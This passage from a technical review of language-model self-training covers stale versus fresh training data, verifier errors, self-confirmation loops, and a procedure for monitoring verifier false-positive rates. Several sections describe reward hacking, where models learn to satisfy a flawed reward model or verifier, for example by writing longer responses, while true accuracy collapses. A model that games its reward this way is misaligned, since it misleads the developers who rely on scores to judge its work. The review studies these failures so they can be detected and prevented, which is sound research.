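Runs were stable when the product of the interval and the learning rate was at most 16 × 10⁻⁷ and collapsed when it was 32 × 10⁻⁷ or more. Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate, and halving the rate doubled the time. The pattern is suspiciously neat partly because the measurement was coarse. Song, Xu and colleagues could date a collapse only to a refresh, so with an interval of 32 updates, the earliest collapse they could record was at update 32. Most settings also had only one run, although three runs of the larger model at the 32-update interval gave identical results.

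The proposed explanation is that the error from stale data grows as the policy moves away from the version that generated the trajectories, and returns to zero at each refresh. If the error keeps pushing the policy in the direction it was already moving, the drift can sustain itself from one refresh to the next. The policy then leaves the region where GRPO's updates are reliable after moving a roughly fixed distance. Qwen3-8B, tested at one interval, followed the same timing rule but took twice as long to collapse at each learning rate that led to collapse.

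Several of the runs that failed had first improved on both training and test problems, so a rising score doesn't show that the data is fresh enough. A lower learning rate can postpone a collapse past the end of a short trial without preventing it. With 32 updates between refreshes, a learning rate of 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ was still stable after about 1,400 updates, while a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷ failed at 320.

Song, Xu and colleagues recommend finding the boundary with a few trial runs, lowering the learning rate in proportion whenever the interval grows, and checking the chosen setting over the full length of training. This rule limits the benefit of longer intervals, because doubling the interval and halving the learning rate uses twice as many trajectories to move the policy about as far between refreshes. The developer still gains time by keeping the machines busy.

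## What regeneration cannot repair

New trajectories contain the policy's current mistakes, but training discourages those mistakes only if the verifier rejects them. Self-confirmation loops can therefore occur without stale data, even in online reinforcement learning, which generates new trajectories throughout training. The "python" runs collapsed on fresh trajectories, and so did long runs that rewarded live majority votes.

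*Beyond Binary* (2026) compares verifiers more directly, using models that write and revise programs over several turns. With a fixed, learned reward model, the true pass rate never clearly rose, and it collapsed after about 190 steps. With rewards from running the programs, GRPO and the paper's own method kept improving. *Beyond Binary* attributes the collapse to programs unlike those the reward model had learned from. The methods differ in other ways too, but they all trained on fresh trajectories, so stale data can't explain the result.

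### Four combinations of data and verifier

Whether the trajectories are fresh is a separate question from whether the verifier changes with the model.

| Trajectories | Verifier | Example | Mismatch removed | Mismatch left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Fixed, outside the model | One-off preference training | None | Old data, plus any errors in its labels |
| Fresh | Fixed, outside the model | Online training with a reward model | Between the policy and its data | Between the policy and the outputs on which the verifier is reliable |
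| Stale | Moves with the model | Stored answers relabelled by the current model | None | Old data, with labels that follow the model's mistakes |
| Fresh | Moves with the model | Live majority voting | Between the policy and its data | Between the verdicts and the truth, which can grow as the policy changes |

None of the four keeps the policy close to its starting model. When a fixed verifier is right about every output, as a proof checker is, fresh data leaves no verifier mismatch. A self-judging model always judges the kind of output it currently writes, but this doesn't make its verdicts more accurate.

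Regeneration can even make a verifier's errors compound. In the earlier example of careful and breezy answers, training the model to match the first round's accepted data raises the share of breezy answers from 1 to 1.7 percent. Further training on the same stored data would leave it there. The share reaches 96 percent only because the model generates new data 15 times, each time from a policy slightly breezier than the last.

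*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies a simplified setting in which the answers are newly generated and the verifier changes during training. Networks rewarded for matching their own majority votes often ended up giving one answer to every input, which earned full reward even though accuracy was no better than chance. The paper attributes this to coupling between inputs, in which an update on one input pushes the answers to others in the same direction. A network without this coupling never collapsed. When the researchers restored it, so that an update affected other inputs about as strongly as its own, virtually every run collapsed. A bonus for a balanced overall mix of answers held back the drift towards a single answer, but another shared pattern, unrelated to the task, could still take over.

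### One-off, periodic and online training

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they copied the latest weights to the model that generated the responses. They checked responses to math problems against an answer key. For ordinary user requests, they scored the responses with a learned reward model and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the preferred and rejected responses for DPO. The last column below gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4o.

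| Updates between refreshes | MATH-500, trained with the answer key | AlpacaEval, trained with the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| One-off data, never refreshed | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| 100 | 58.9% | Unstable |
| 10 | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| 1 | 58.7% | 62.8% |

Regeneration helped with both rewards, and refreshing every ten updates worked almost as well as refreshing at every update. But regeneration didn't correct the reward model's preference for long responses, and responses grew longer under both periodic and online training. The model trained online with the reward model also fell from 47.4 to 35.0 percent on MATH-500. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward from each run, so their results don't show whether performance would have declined with more training.

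*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes experiments by Tang and colleagues in which online and offline training both over-optimised an imperfect reward. Offline training lost more performance, and neither the coverage nor the quality of its data convincingly explained why. Fresh trajectories therefore seem to reduce this damage without preventing it. No experiment appears to have run one-off, periodic and online training under the same flawed verifier until the verifier's errors caused a collapse, so it is unclear whether regeneration would delay or hasten it.

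### Refreshing the judgements

A developer can also keep the trajectories and relabel them. This helps if the new labels add information from outside the model, but labels from the model itself can speed up the self-confirmation loop.

Suppose a developer stores eight trajectories for the problem about Beth's cookies, five with the right answer, 6, and three with the answer 3. A majority vote accepts 6, so under GRPO each right trajectory gets an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. Training on other problems then makes the model more likely to read a batch as one dozen, until most of its new answers are 3. With their original labels, the stored trajectories still push the model back towards 6. If the developer relabels them with the model's current majority answer, each wrong trajectory gets +1.29 and each right one −0.77, and they push the model further towards 3. This is consistent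 with the long runs of Shafayat and colleagues, in which stored labels were safer than live votes.

For labels from outside the model, Gao and colleagues estimated how much it should help to retrain a reward model on new human feedback. They split a reinforcement learning run into k equal stages, each with a newly trained reward model. With d again for the square root of the KL and β for the effect of the reward model's errors, their fitted formula predicts that the final gold reward increases by

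β × d × log k.

Going from one stage to two therefore adds as much as going from four to eight. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as easy to over-optimise as the last, and Gao and colleagues expected the estimate to fail when the stages became very short. Retraining also doesn't correct some errors, such as independent noise in the scores, because these affect the formula's other coefficient, α.

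In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the benefit of retraining also levelled off. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust choice there, but it limited how far the policy could improve.

New labels aren't always necessary. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) repeatedly retrain the reward model on its original human comparisons, using importance weights to match them to the current policy's outputs. The judgments still come from people, so they can't drift with the policy. But reweighting can't provide judgments about kinds of output that nobody has labelled.

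### Agents that teach themselves

In *self-distillation*, a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information in its prompt. In *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it to train agents that answer questions by searching the web. After each round, a language model summarised the agent's trajectories as written lessons. A copy of the agent with these lessons in its prompt served as the teacher, and the agent learned to match the teacher's predictions without seeing the lessons.

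When the teacher commented on the agent's own fresh trajectories, performance rose in the first round and then fell. Training on complete trajectories written by the teacher was more stable. Chen, Yang and colleagues argue that once an agent's trajectory has gone wrong, the teacher can only correct individual steps, not demonstrate a good approach from the start. Unlike DAgger's expert, this teacher is the same model as the agent, with better notes. In one variant, the teacher received the same lessons at every step, and by the third round its agents answered prematurely 64 percent of the time. Choosing lessons to suit each step eliminated premature answers but didn't always prevent the decline in performance.

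*ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) found a similar collapse even though it replaced the data in every cycle. Its agents did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and crafted items in a text version of Minecraft. In each ALFWorld cycle, the current agent attempted 960 tasks and wrote a short summary of what had worked or failed in each attempt. A frozen copy that could see the summaries then taught the agent for 30 updates. The updated agent made the next set of attempts and became the next teacher.

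Jin and colleagues tested two existing methods, OEL and SDPO. OEL samples a new response from the agent for every update, while their version of SDPO generates responses once at the start of each cycle and reuses them. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-8B on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, where the untrained model succeeded 57.0 percent of the time.

| Training | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
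| OEL (fresh responses) | 66.7% | 61.7% | 41.4% |
| SDPO (reused responses) | 66.1% | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 70.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 72.1% | 73.2% | 75.3% |
| Fine-tuning on successful attempts | 60.4% | 61.2% | 63.8% |

Performance fell more with the method that used fresher responses. Fine-tuning on attempts that the simulation scored as successful gave smaller gains but no collapse. This method relies on an outside check, but that didn't guarantee stability. In the crafting game, its score fell from 66.0 to 58.7 percent over three cycles.

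The teacher deteriorated along with the agent. On a fixed set of tasks, summaries initially raised the success rate of the smaller Qwen3-4B from 39.6 to 49.2 percent. After three cycles without ReSAIL's safeguard for the teacher, the model succeeded 44.8 percent of the time with summaries and 45.6 percent without them. Because the summaries no longer helped, the agent had little to learn from the teacher.

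ReSAIL makes three changes. It trains on the steps where the summary most alters the teacher's predictions (the top 5 percent in ALFWorld). It gives each trajectory with selected steps equal weight. It also adds a penalty that keeps the agent's predictions close to the frozen teacher's when both are given the summary, so that the agent can still use summaries when it becomes the teacher.

The penalty matters most over several cycles. With OEL and Qwen3-4B, step selection alone raised first-cycle success from 47.1 to 61.5 percent, but by the third cycle success had fallen to 37.8 percent, about the same as plain OEL. With all three changes, third-cycle success was 67.2 percent. Across models and tasks, ReSAIL raised final success rates by an average of 22.5 points. Jin and colleagues measured computing time in only one setting, where training with ReSAIL took 23 percent more.

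Limiting how much the model changes in each cycle may do more to prevent the collapse than preserving the teacher's skill. A similar penalty on predictions made without summaries gave 65.9 percent, almost as good as 67.2. The study covers only three cycles, and its error bars come from repeated tests of the trained models, not from repeated training.

### Fresh data with an exact verifier

Self-training can narrow the range of problems a model can solve even when the data is fresh and the verifier is exact. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, had a version of Qwen3-4B write short programs that transform text, such as names and dates. The model saw two examples of each transformation, and an interpreter checked its program exactly by running it on further examples. In each round, the model attempted new tasks, and Strozzi trained the next version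 only on that round's correct programs.

After two rounds, the trained model solved more problems than the starting model when each had eight attempts, but fewer when each had 64.

| Problems and attempts | Before self-training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Easier, 8 attempts | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easier, 64 attempts | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder, 8 attempts | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Harder, 64 attempts | 57.5% | 52.5% |

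The starting model also did better with 64 attempts in all four training runs, on both sets of problems. To see how this can happen, suppose training raises the chance of solving one problem from 10 to 40 percent per attempt but lowers the chance of solving a harder one from 2 to 0.5 percent. With eight attempts, the average chance of solving a problem rises from 36 to 51 percent. With 64 attempts, the starting model was already almost certain to solve the first problem, but the chance of solving the second falls from 73 to 27 percent, so the average drops from 86 to 64 percent.

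New trajectories can't easily reverse this, because they will rarely contain solutions the policy rarely writes. The problem also wasn't visible in the training data, where the average number of different correct programs per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05 even as the trained model solved fewer problems when given many attempts.

Strozzi cautions that the result covers only one small model, one programming language and two rounds. It also conflicts with ProRL, by Liu and colleagues, in which a model trained with much longer reinforcement learning solved problems that the original model never solved. ProRL used more varied tasks and periodically reset its reference model. A model trained with an exact verifier may therefore still narrow, though it doesn't always.

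Lin (2026) reports a more dramatic failure in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, where accuracy itself collapsed. Lin trained Qwen2.5-7B on competitive programming problems with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that normally uses fresh samples, and rewarded programs only if they passed an automatic grader. In a single 200-step run, the pass rate rose from 25 to 81 percent in about 50 steps, then fell almost to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude from this work in their survey that the optimisation process alone can make self-training fail, even when the reward is sound.

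Gaps in the grader's tests can't easily explain the fall, because the grader's own score fell too. Lin suggests that training narrowed the policy around brittle habits, but the experiments didn't test this because they tracked only the pass rate. Penalties for moving away from a reference model didn't help. In three consecutive 50-step runs, each starting where the last had ended, the model's final pass rates were 6, 75 and 22 percent without a penalty, and 7, 10 and 8 percent with one.

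The size of the effect is uncertain. In shorter runs of 20 steps, the final pass rate was about 17 points below the peak with both REINFORCE and GRPO. But the peak is the highest of up to 20 noisy readings, so it would exceed the last reading even if performance were flat. Held-out tests are also inconsistent. After five runs in a row, the model solved 12.3 percent of problems in one evaluation, compared with 25.0 percent for the untrained model. In another evaluation, models trained for five runs solved 41.5 percent.

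Lin also tried stopping each run soon after its expected peak and starting the next from the best checkpoint. After ten runs, the pass rate was 22.2 percent, compared with 11.8 percent for ordinary REINFORCE and 20.7 percent for GRPO. Combining GRPO with early stopping improved on GRPO alone in two of three trials. In the third, the pass rate held steady through nine runs and fell to zero in the tenth.

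## Giving the verifier information the model lacks

A verifier helps a model only where the two make different mistakes. Suppose a model misreads each of Beth's batches as one dozen cookies and answers 3. If the same model checks that answer by solving the problem again, it will probably make the same mistake and accept 3. Four kinds of outside information can prevent this, and each catches different mistakes.

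| Source | What it adds | On the cookie problem | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | A correct answer, often with a correct method | Shows that 3 is wrong | Flawed reasoning, if the check compares only answers |
| Execution or recomputation | The real result of a program or calculation | Catches 8 × 12 = 86 but passes 48 ÷ 16 = 3 | A wrong plan carried out correctly |
| Other models | Judgments learned from different training | May read the batches correctly | Mistakes that all the models share |
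| A small labelled set | The verifier's measured error rates | Shows how often the verifier accepts such answers | Errors too rare to appear in the set |

Execution suits tasks that leave a result a program can inspect. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes preparing training data for a 560-billion-parameter model that uses software tools by running the code for each synthetic trajectory and checking the final state of a database. If the databases behind the tools contradict one another, however, a valid sequence of tool calls can fail, and training then penalises a correct solution. Meituan therefore added a tool to an environment only once everything the tool depended on was in place.

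### Learning to check from reference solutions

An answer key shows that a solution is wrong but not where it went wrong. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, start from the observation that a model that can't find a flaw on its own often can when it sees a correct solution, because it then only has to compare the two. Their method, published in May 2026, trains a verifier for a loop in which one model writes a solution, the verifier accepts it or explains what is wrong, and the first model revises it, for up to 20 rounds. The verifier's training has four steps:

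1. The generator attempts the training problems.
2. A copy of the model, the student, sees a problem and an attempt, and writes a verdict with feedback.
3. A second copy, the teacher, sees the reference solution as well. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's.
4. Reinforcement learning also rewards the student when its verdict matches the answer key.

After training, the student works without reference solutions. Fine-tuning it on the teacher's written feedback did not improve it. Wu and Raghunathan attribute this to the same mismatch that motivates regeneration, in which the student trained on the teacher's text but has to continue its own.

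Qwen3-8B served as both generator and verifier, and was tested on science questions it had failed in every preliminary attempt. It solved 1.5 percent of these without verification, 2.1 percent with an untrained verifier and 21.0 percent with the trained one. Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, solved 8.9 percent without verification, though it didn't have 20 rounds of revision.

The gains on mathematics were smaller. Wu and Raghunathan say that the trained verifier roughly doubled accuracy on hard problems. Accuracy reached 5.5 percent on problems the model had never solved. On problems the model had solved less than a fifth of the time, accuracy rose by a third, from 20.6 percent with the untrained verifier to 27.4 percent with the trained one.

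Better feedback explains part of this. When Wu and Raghunathan replaced all the verdicts with correct ones, feedback from the untrained verifier raised accuracy on the second group by 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution was wrong. Feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

They then trained the generator inside the loop, keeping the verifier frozen and using the answer key to reward the final solution. The generator had already stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. After training in the loop, its accuracy rose by 33 percent in relative terms after the last round of revision, and by about 30 percent on first attempts without the verifier. Continuing ordinary reinforcement learning for the same number of steps brought no gain.

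This removes the circularity while the generator is being trained, but not when the model faces new problems. In training, bad feedback can mislead the generator, but a wrong final answer earns no reward even if the verifier approves it. New problems come without a reference solution, so the verifier again depends on what the model has learned. Nobody checks the teacher's explanations, so a teacher that misreads a reference solution passes on its mistake.

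The answer key may also matter more than the reference solutions. In one comparison, the generator was trained in the loop with feedback it gave itself, without having been trained to give feedback, and its rewards still came from the answer key.

| Generator training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, with its own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
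| In the loop, with the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

About four fifths of the improvement on first attempts therefore needed no reference solutions, only correct final answers.

Rewarding a model for right answers doesn't reliably make it a better judge of solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Yuxin Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of answer key to reward one set of models for solving problems and another for correctly judging their own solutions. Both sets were then tested on judging solutions by a different model. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve problems left its accuracy as a judge at about 46 percent, while training it to judge raised that to 62.3 percent. A three-billion-parameter model became a worse judge when trained to solve. A seven-billion-parameter model improved as a judge almost as much either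 way, so the difference between the two kinds of training may shrink in larger models. At all three sizes, the models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve.

### Letting verified outcomes direct self-guidance

A model that sees the reference solution can also give much denser guidance than a single reward per trajectory. Huang, Panaganti and colleagues (2026), in *FlowBalance*, have a frozen copy of the policy read the reference solution and then rate every token of trajectories the policy has already written. The guidance score, G, is the average amount by which this copy raises a token's log-probability above the starting model's. Since the informed copy can still favour a plausible failure, the answer key decides the direction in which its guidance counts:

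score = η × A + β × G × sign of A.

A is the GRPO advantage, and η and β set the weight of each part. The formula keeps the guidance for trajectories with a positive advantage, reverses it for those with a negative one, and drops it when all the rewards in a group are equal. The training target is each trajectory's starting probability multiplied by e^(score ÷ τ), where τ is a temperature, with the results rescaled to add up to 1.

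Suppose the informed copy gives a wrong trajectory a G of 0.5, with β and τ both 1. Following the guidance would multiply the trajectory's weight by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Reversing it multiplies the weight by e^-0.5, or about 0.61. Reversal therefore raises the odds of a correct trajectory over this one by a factor of e, about 2.7, compared with following the guidance.

When the informed copy is right about a failure, G is negative, so the rule's reversal makes the wrong trajectory slightly more likely than the answer key alone would. With the default weights, 15 for η and 1 for β, the verdict usually outweighs this effect. The rule also does not protect against false positives in the verifier, since a wrong trajectory that passes keeps its favourable guidance.

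Qwen3-8B averaged 67.6 percent on five math benchmarks with FlowBalance and 65.5 with GRPO. FlowRL, which shapes probabilities similarly but without the guidance, scored 65.9, so the guidance probably added less than two points. A method that trained the model to directly imitate a copy of itself given the reference solution, without checking outcomes, scored 41.2 percent, and its responses became much shorter. Tripling the weight of FlowBalance's guidance lowered its average to 66.0. Outside information about the answer is therefore not enough if the model learns to imitate everything that comes with it.

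### Filtering without outside labels

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, published in May 2026, provide the main evidence against the need for outside information. Their model received only questions, with no answers, stronger teacher or software tools. It wrote eight solutions to each question and put each through three checks:

- It guessed the question from the solution and compared this guess with the real question.
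- It looked for errors of fact, calculation or logic.
- It judged whether the solution was complete and correct.

The model ran each check five times. A solution passed only if all five verdicts were favourable, and the first passing solution for each question went into the training set. The table shows the change in accuracy for Qwen3-4B, averaged over two test sets in each subject.

| Training data | Math | Science | Programming |
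|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered solutions | +2.4 | +3.3 | −1.6 |
| One solution per question, five repeats | +1.5 | +2.6 | +4.0 |
| Eight solutions per question, five repeats | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |

Accepted solutions have to be better training data than unfiltered ones, and repeating a check can't ensure that by itself. Suppose a check accepts 95 percent of right solutions and 60 percent of wrong ones. Passing it multiplies the odds that a solution is right by 0.95 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.6. If five repeats made independent errors, passing all five would multiply the odds by 0.95⁵ ÷ 0.6⁵, or about 10. If they made the same errors every time, the factor would stay at 1.6. Asking different questions gives the errors more chance to differ. On math, repeating one correctness check five times raised accuracy by 4.9 points, while the three checks raised it by 8.4.

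The filter also has to leave enough data. When the model wrote only one solution per question, the strict filter did worse than no filter on math and science. Keeping every accepted solution instead of one per question reduced the math gain to 4.9 points. The smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) improved on average but fell from 12.3 to 11.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

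These gains are consistent with the principle, because a model can hold information that its ordinary answers don't use. The generation-verification gap measures this unused information, and it shrank to nearly zero within two or three rounds in the earlier self-filtering experiments. Lee and Liang trained for only one round, so their results don't show whether the gap would last longer with stricter checks. Math and science scores also improved without a filter, which suggests that part of the gain came from something other than the filter. For example, the "unfiltered" data already excluded incomplete solutions, which may have taught the model to finish its answers.

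Outside labels also determined when to stop training. Lee and Liang trained only on data from the model, but they chose which checkpoint of each run to keep by testing it on benchmarks with known answers. They warn that the method can reinforce systematic mistakes and make a model more confident in flawed reasoning.

### Combining weak verifiers

When no reference solution exists, other models can serve as verifiers because they make different errors. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, introduced Weaver, which combines the verdicts of 33 reward models and language model judges. They used it to choose among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, without training that model.

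Weaver first converts every score into an acceptance or rejection and drops verifiers that look unhelpful. It then estimates how accurate the others are, mostly from how often they agree. If p is the share of right answers, and two verifiers make their errors independently, then

rate at which both accept = p × TPR₁ × TPR₂ + (1 − p) × FPR₁ × FPR₂.

Subtracting the agreement expected by chance, which is the product of their separate acceptance rates, leaves

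excess agreement = p × (1 − p) × J₁ × J₂.

Two verifiers that are both better than guessing agree more often than chance would predict, and with three verifiers this excess agreement is enough to calculate each one's J. Suppose half the answers are right (p = 0.5) and the excess agreement is 0.075 between verifiers 1 and 2, 0.030 between 1 and 3, and 0.025 between 2 and 3. Then J₁² is 0.075 × 0.030 ÷ (0.025 × 0.25), or 0.36, so J₁ is 0.6. The same method gives 0.5 for J₂ and 0.2 for J₃. Weaver fits all the pairs at once and gives more weight to verifiers with better estimated error rates. It estimates p from a labelled set of about 1 percent of the questions, typically five to ten.

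The square root could also be negative, so the calculation has to assume that most of the verifiers are better than chance. The assumption of independent errors is riskier, because verifiers can agree by sharing a mistake. Suppose three verifiers all accept only the answers that contain a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. Each verifier has a J of zero, but because they always agree, the excess agreement is 0.25 for every pair and the formula gives each of them a J of 1.

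In practice, the verifiers' errors differed enough to be useful. *Weaver*, a blog post by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, reports that single verifiers were right 43 to 62 percent of the time on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 20 agreed, their joint decision was right 91 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent when they split evenly. The 91 percent figure covers only cases of broad agreement, which may be the easier ones.

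Averaged over four benchmarks, Llama's first answer was right 68.4 percent of the time, its majority answer 72.2 percent and Weaver's choice 87.7 percent. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.9 percent. Weighting ten leading reward models equally gave only 69.1 percent, so the estimated weights matter a lot.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, which they attribute to shared biases on hard examples. Weaver also performed poorly on a set of very hard problems with few correct answers to find. Both limits matter more in training than in choosing answers. A policy trained on Weaver's judgments could learn to produce whatever mistakes the verifiers share.

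### Silent negative transfer

A verifier that has worked on one task can do harm on another without any sign of trouble in the training data. Jianzhe Lin calls this *silent negative transfer* in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, a Meta study first released in June 2026. (The Lin who trained models on competitive programming is a different researcher.) In the study, each model wrote four responses to each question about an image, and one of two versions of Google's Gemini scored them without seeing the correct answer. DPO then trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one.

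On MathVista, a set of visual math problems, this raised one model's accuracy by 9.6 points on the questions used for training and by 8.0 points on new ones. The same method gave different results on MMMU, a set of questions from many academic subjects. The table shows averages over six combinations of model and verifier.

| Preferences used for training on MMMU | Training questions | Held-out questions |
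|---|---|---|
| All pairs, ordered by the verifier | +3.5 | −1.4 |
| Pairs with a confidently chosen response | +5.9 | +1.0 |
| Pairs ordered by the true answers | +6.7 | +0.8 |

Even true answers brought little improvement on new questions, so most of the contrast between the two columns comes from learning that doesn't carry over. The verifier's mistakes account for about two points. The loss of 1.4 points is uncertain, because the held-out set had only 200 questions and four of the six combinations got worse. But the broader warning holds, since the gain on training questions would have looked like success in every version.

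The verifier often had no correct response to choose. With one four-billion-parameter model, at least one of the four responses was correct on only 58 percent of the questions, and the preferred response was correct in 41 percent of the training pairs. To fix this, Lin keeps a pair only if the verifier scores the preferred response at least 0.9. This raised the share of correct preferred responses to 64 percent and cut the share of pairs in which a wrong response was preferred to a correct one from 12.0 to 4.6 percent.

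Selecting pairs by the difference between the two scores didn't work, because a response can score far above a terrible alternative and still be wrong. The confidence threshold can also fail if the verifier is most confident about its systematic errors. Lin tested the threshold for one round of training, so its effect over repeated rounds is unknown.

### Monitoring the verifier during training

Each of these studies suggests part of a procedure for catching a failing verifier. Lin's results call for questions that training never touches. Wu and Raghunathan observed an untrained verifier's scores rise over rounds of revision while accuracy stood still, so a developer needs to compare the two directly. And because a verifier's error rates change with the outputs it judges, a measurement made before training soon goes out of date. The procedure has five steps:

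1. Before training, set aside questions with reliable answers, similar to the training questions but not duplicates of them. Keep a second set sealed for the final test.
2. After each round, have the new policy answer the monitoring questions, and score its answers with both the verifier and the reliable answers.
3. Compare the verifier reward with true accuracy, and calculate TPR and FPR from these newest answers.
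4. Read a sample of accepted training trajectories in full to look for lucky guesses.
5. Apply a stopping rule chosen before training, and return to the last checkpoint that passed it.

The stopping rule has to allow for chance. Suppose a developer sets aside 1,000 monitoring questions and decides to stop if the FPR is clearly more than double its starting value, or if the verifier reward clearly rises over a round while accuracy doesn't. "Clearly" means by more than the 95 percent margin of error. The figures below are invented and assume one answer per question.

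| After round | Right answers | Accepted answers | Wrong answers accepted | FPR | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 | 420 | 60 of 600 | 10% | 86% |
| 1 | 480 | 497 | 65 of 520 | 13% | 87% |
| 2 | 530 | 571 | 94 of 470 | 20% | 84% |
| 3 | 535 | 645 | 163 of 465 | 35% | 75% |
| 4 | 490 | 722 | 281 of 510 | 55% | 61% |

After round 1, the verifier reward is 49.7 percent and accuracy is 48.0 percent. They are close partly because the 48 right answers that the verifier rejects nearly offset the 65 wrong ones it accepts. A small difference between reward and accuracy can therefore hide many verifier errors, so the procedure also measures the FPR.

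Round 2 passes. Accuracy has risen by 5 points, slightly more than the margin of error of about 4.4 points for a difference between two rounds. The false positive rate has doubled to 20 percent, which is the limit. Its margin of error is about 3.6 points with 470 wrong answers, so it is not clearly above the limit.

Round 3 fails both checks. The FPR is 35 percent, with a margin of about 4.3 points, and the verifier reward has risen by 7.4 points while accuracy has risen by only 0.5. The developer stops and returns to the policy from round 2. Had training continued, the reward would have reached 72 percent in round 4 while accuracy fell to 49 percent.

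A smaller monitoring set can still reveal a large failure. With 100 questions, the margin of error for a change in accuracy is about 14 points, so the useful gain in round 2 would be too small to detect, but an FPR of 55 percent would be obvious. Sampling several answers per question helps less than adding questions, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

After stopping, the developer needs to repair the verifier before generating more data. The wrongly accepted answers from round 3 show what to repair. If they share a phrase or format, a rule or a retrained judge may catch them. If they contain calculation errors, redoing the calculations may be enough. If they are plausible solutions that every available judge accepts, the developer needs new reference answers or human review. The developer can then run the repaired verifier on the stored answers from every round, but should also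 test it on the next policy's answers.
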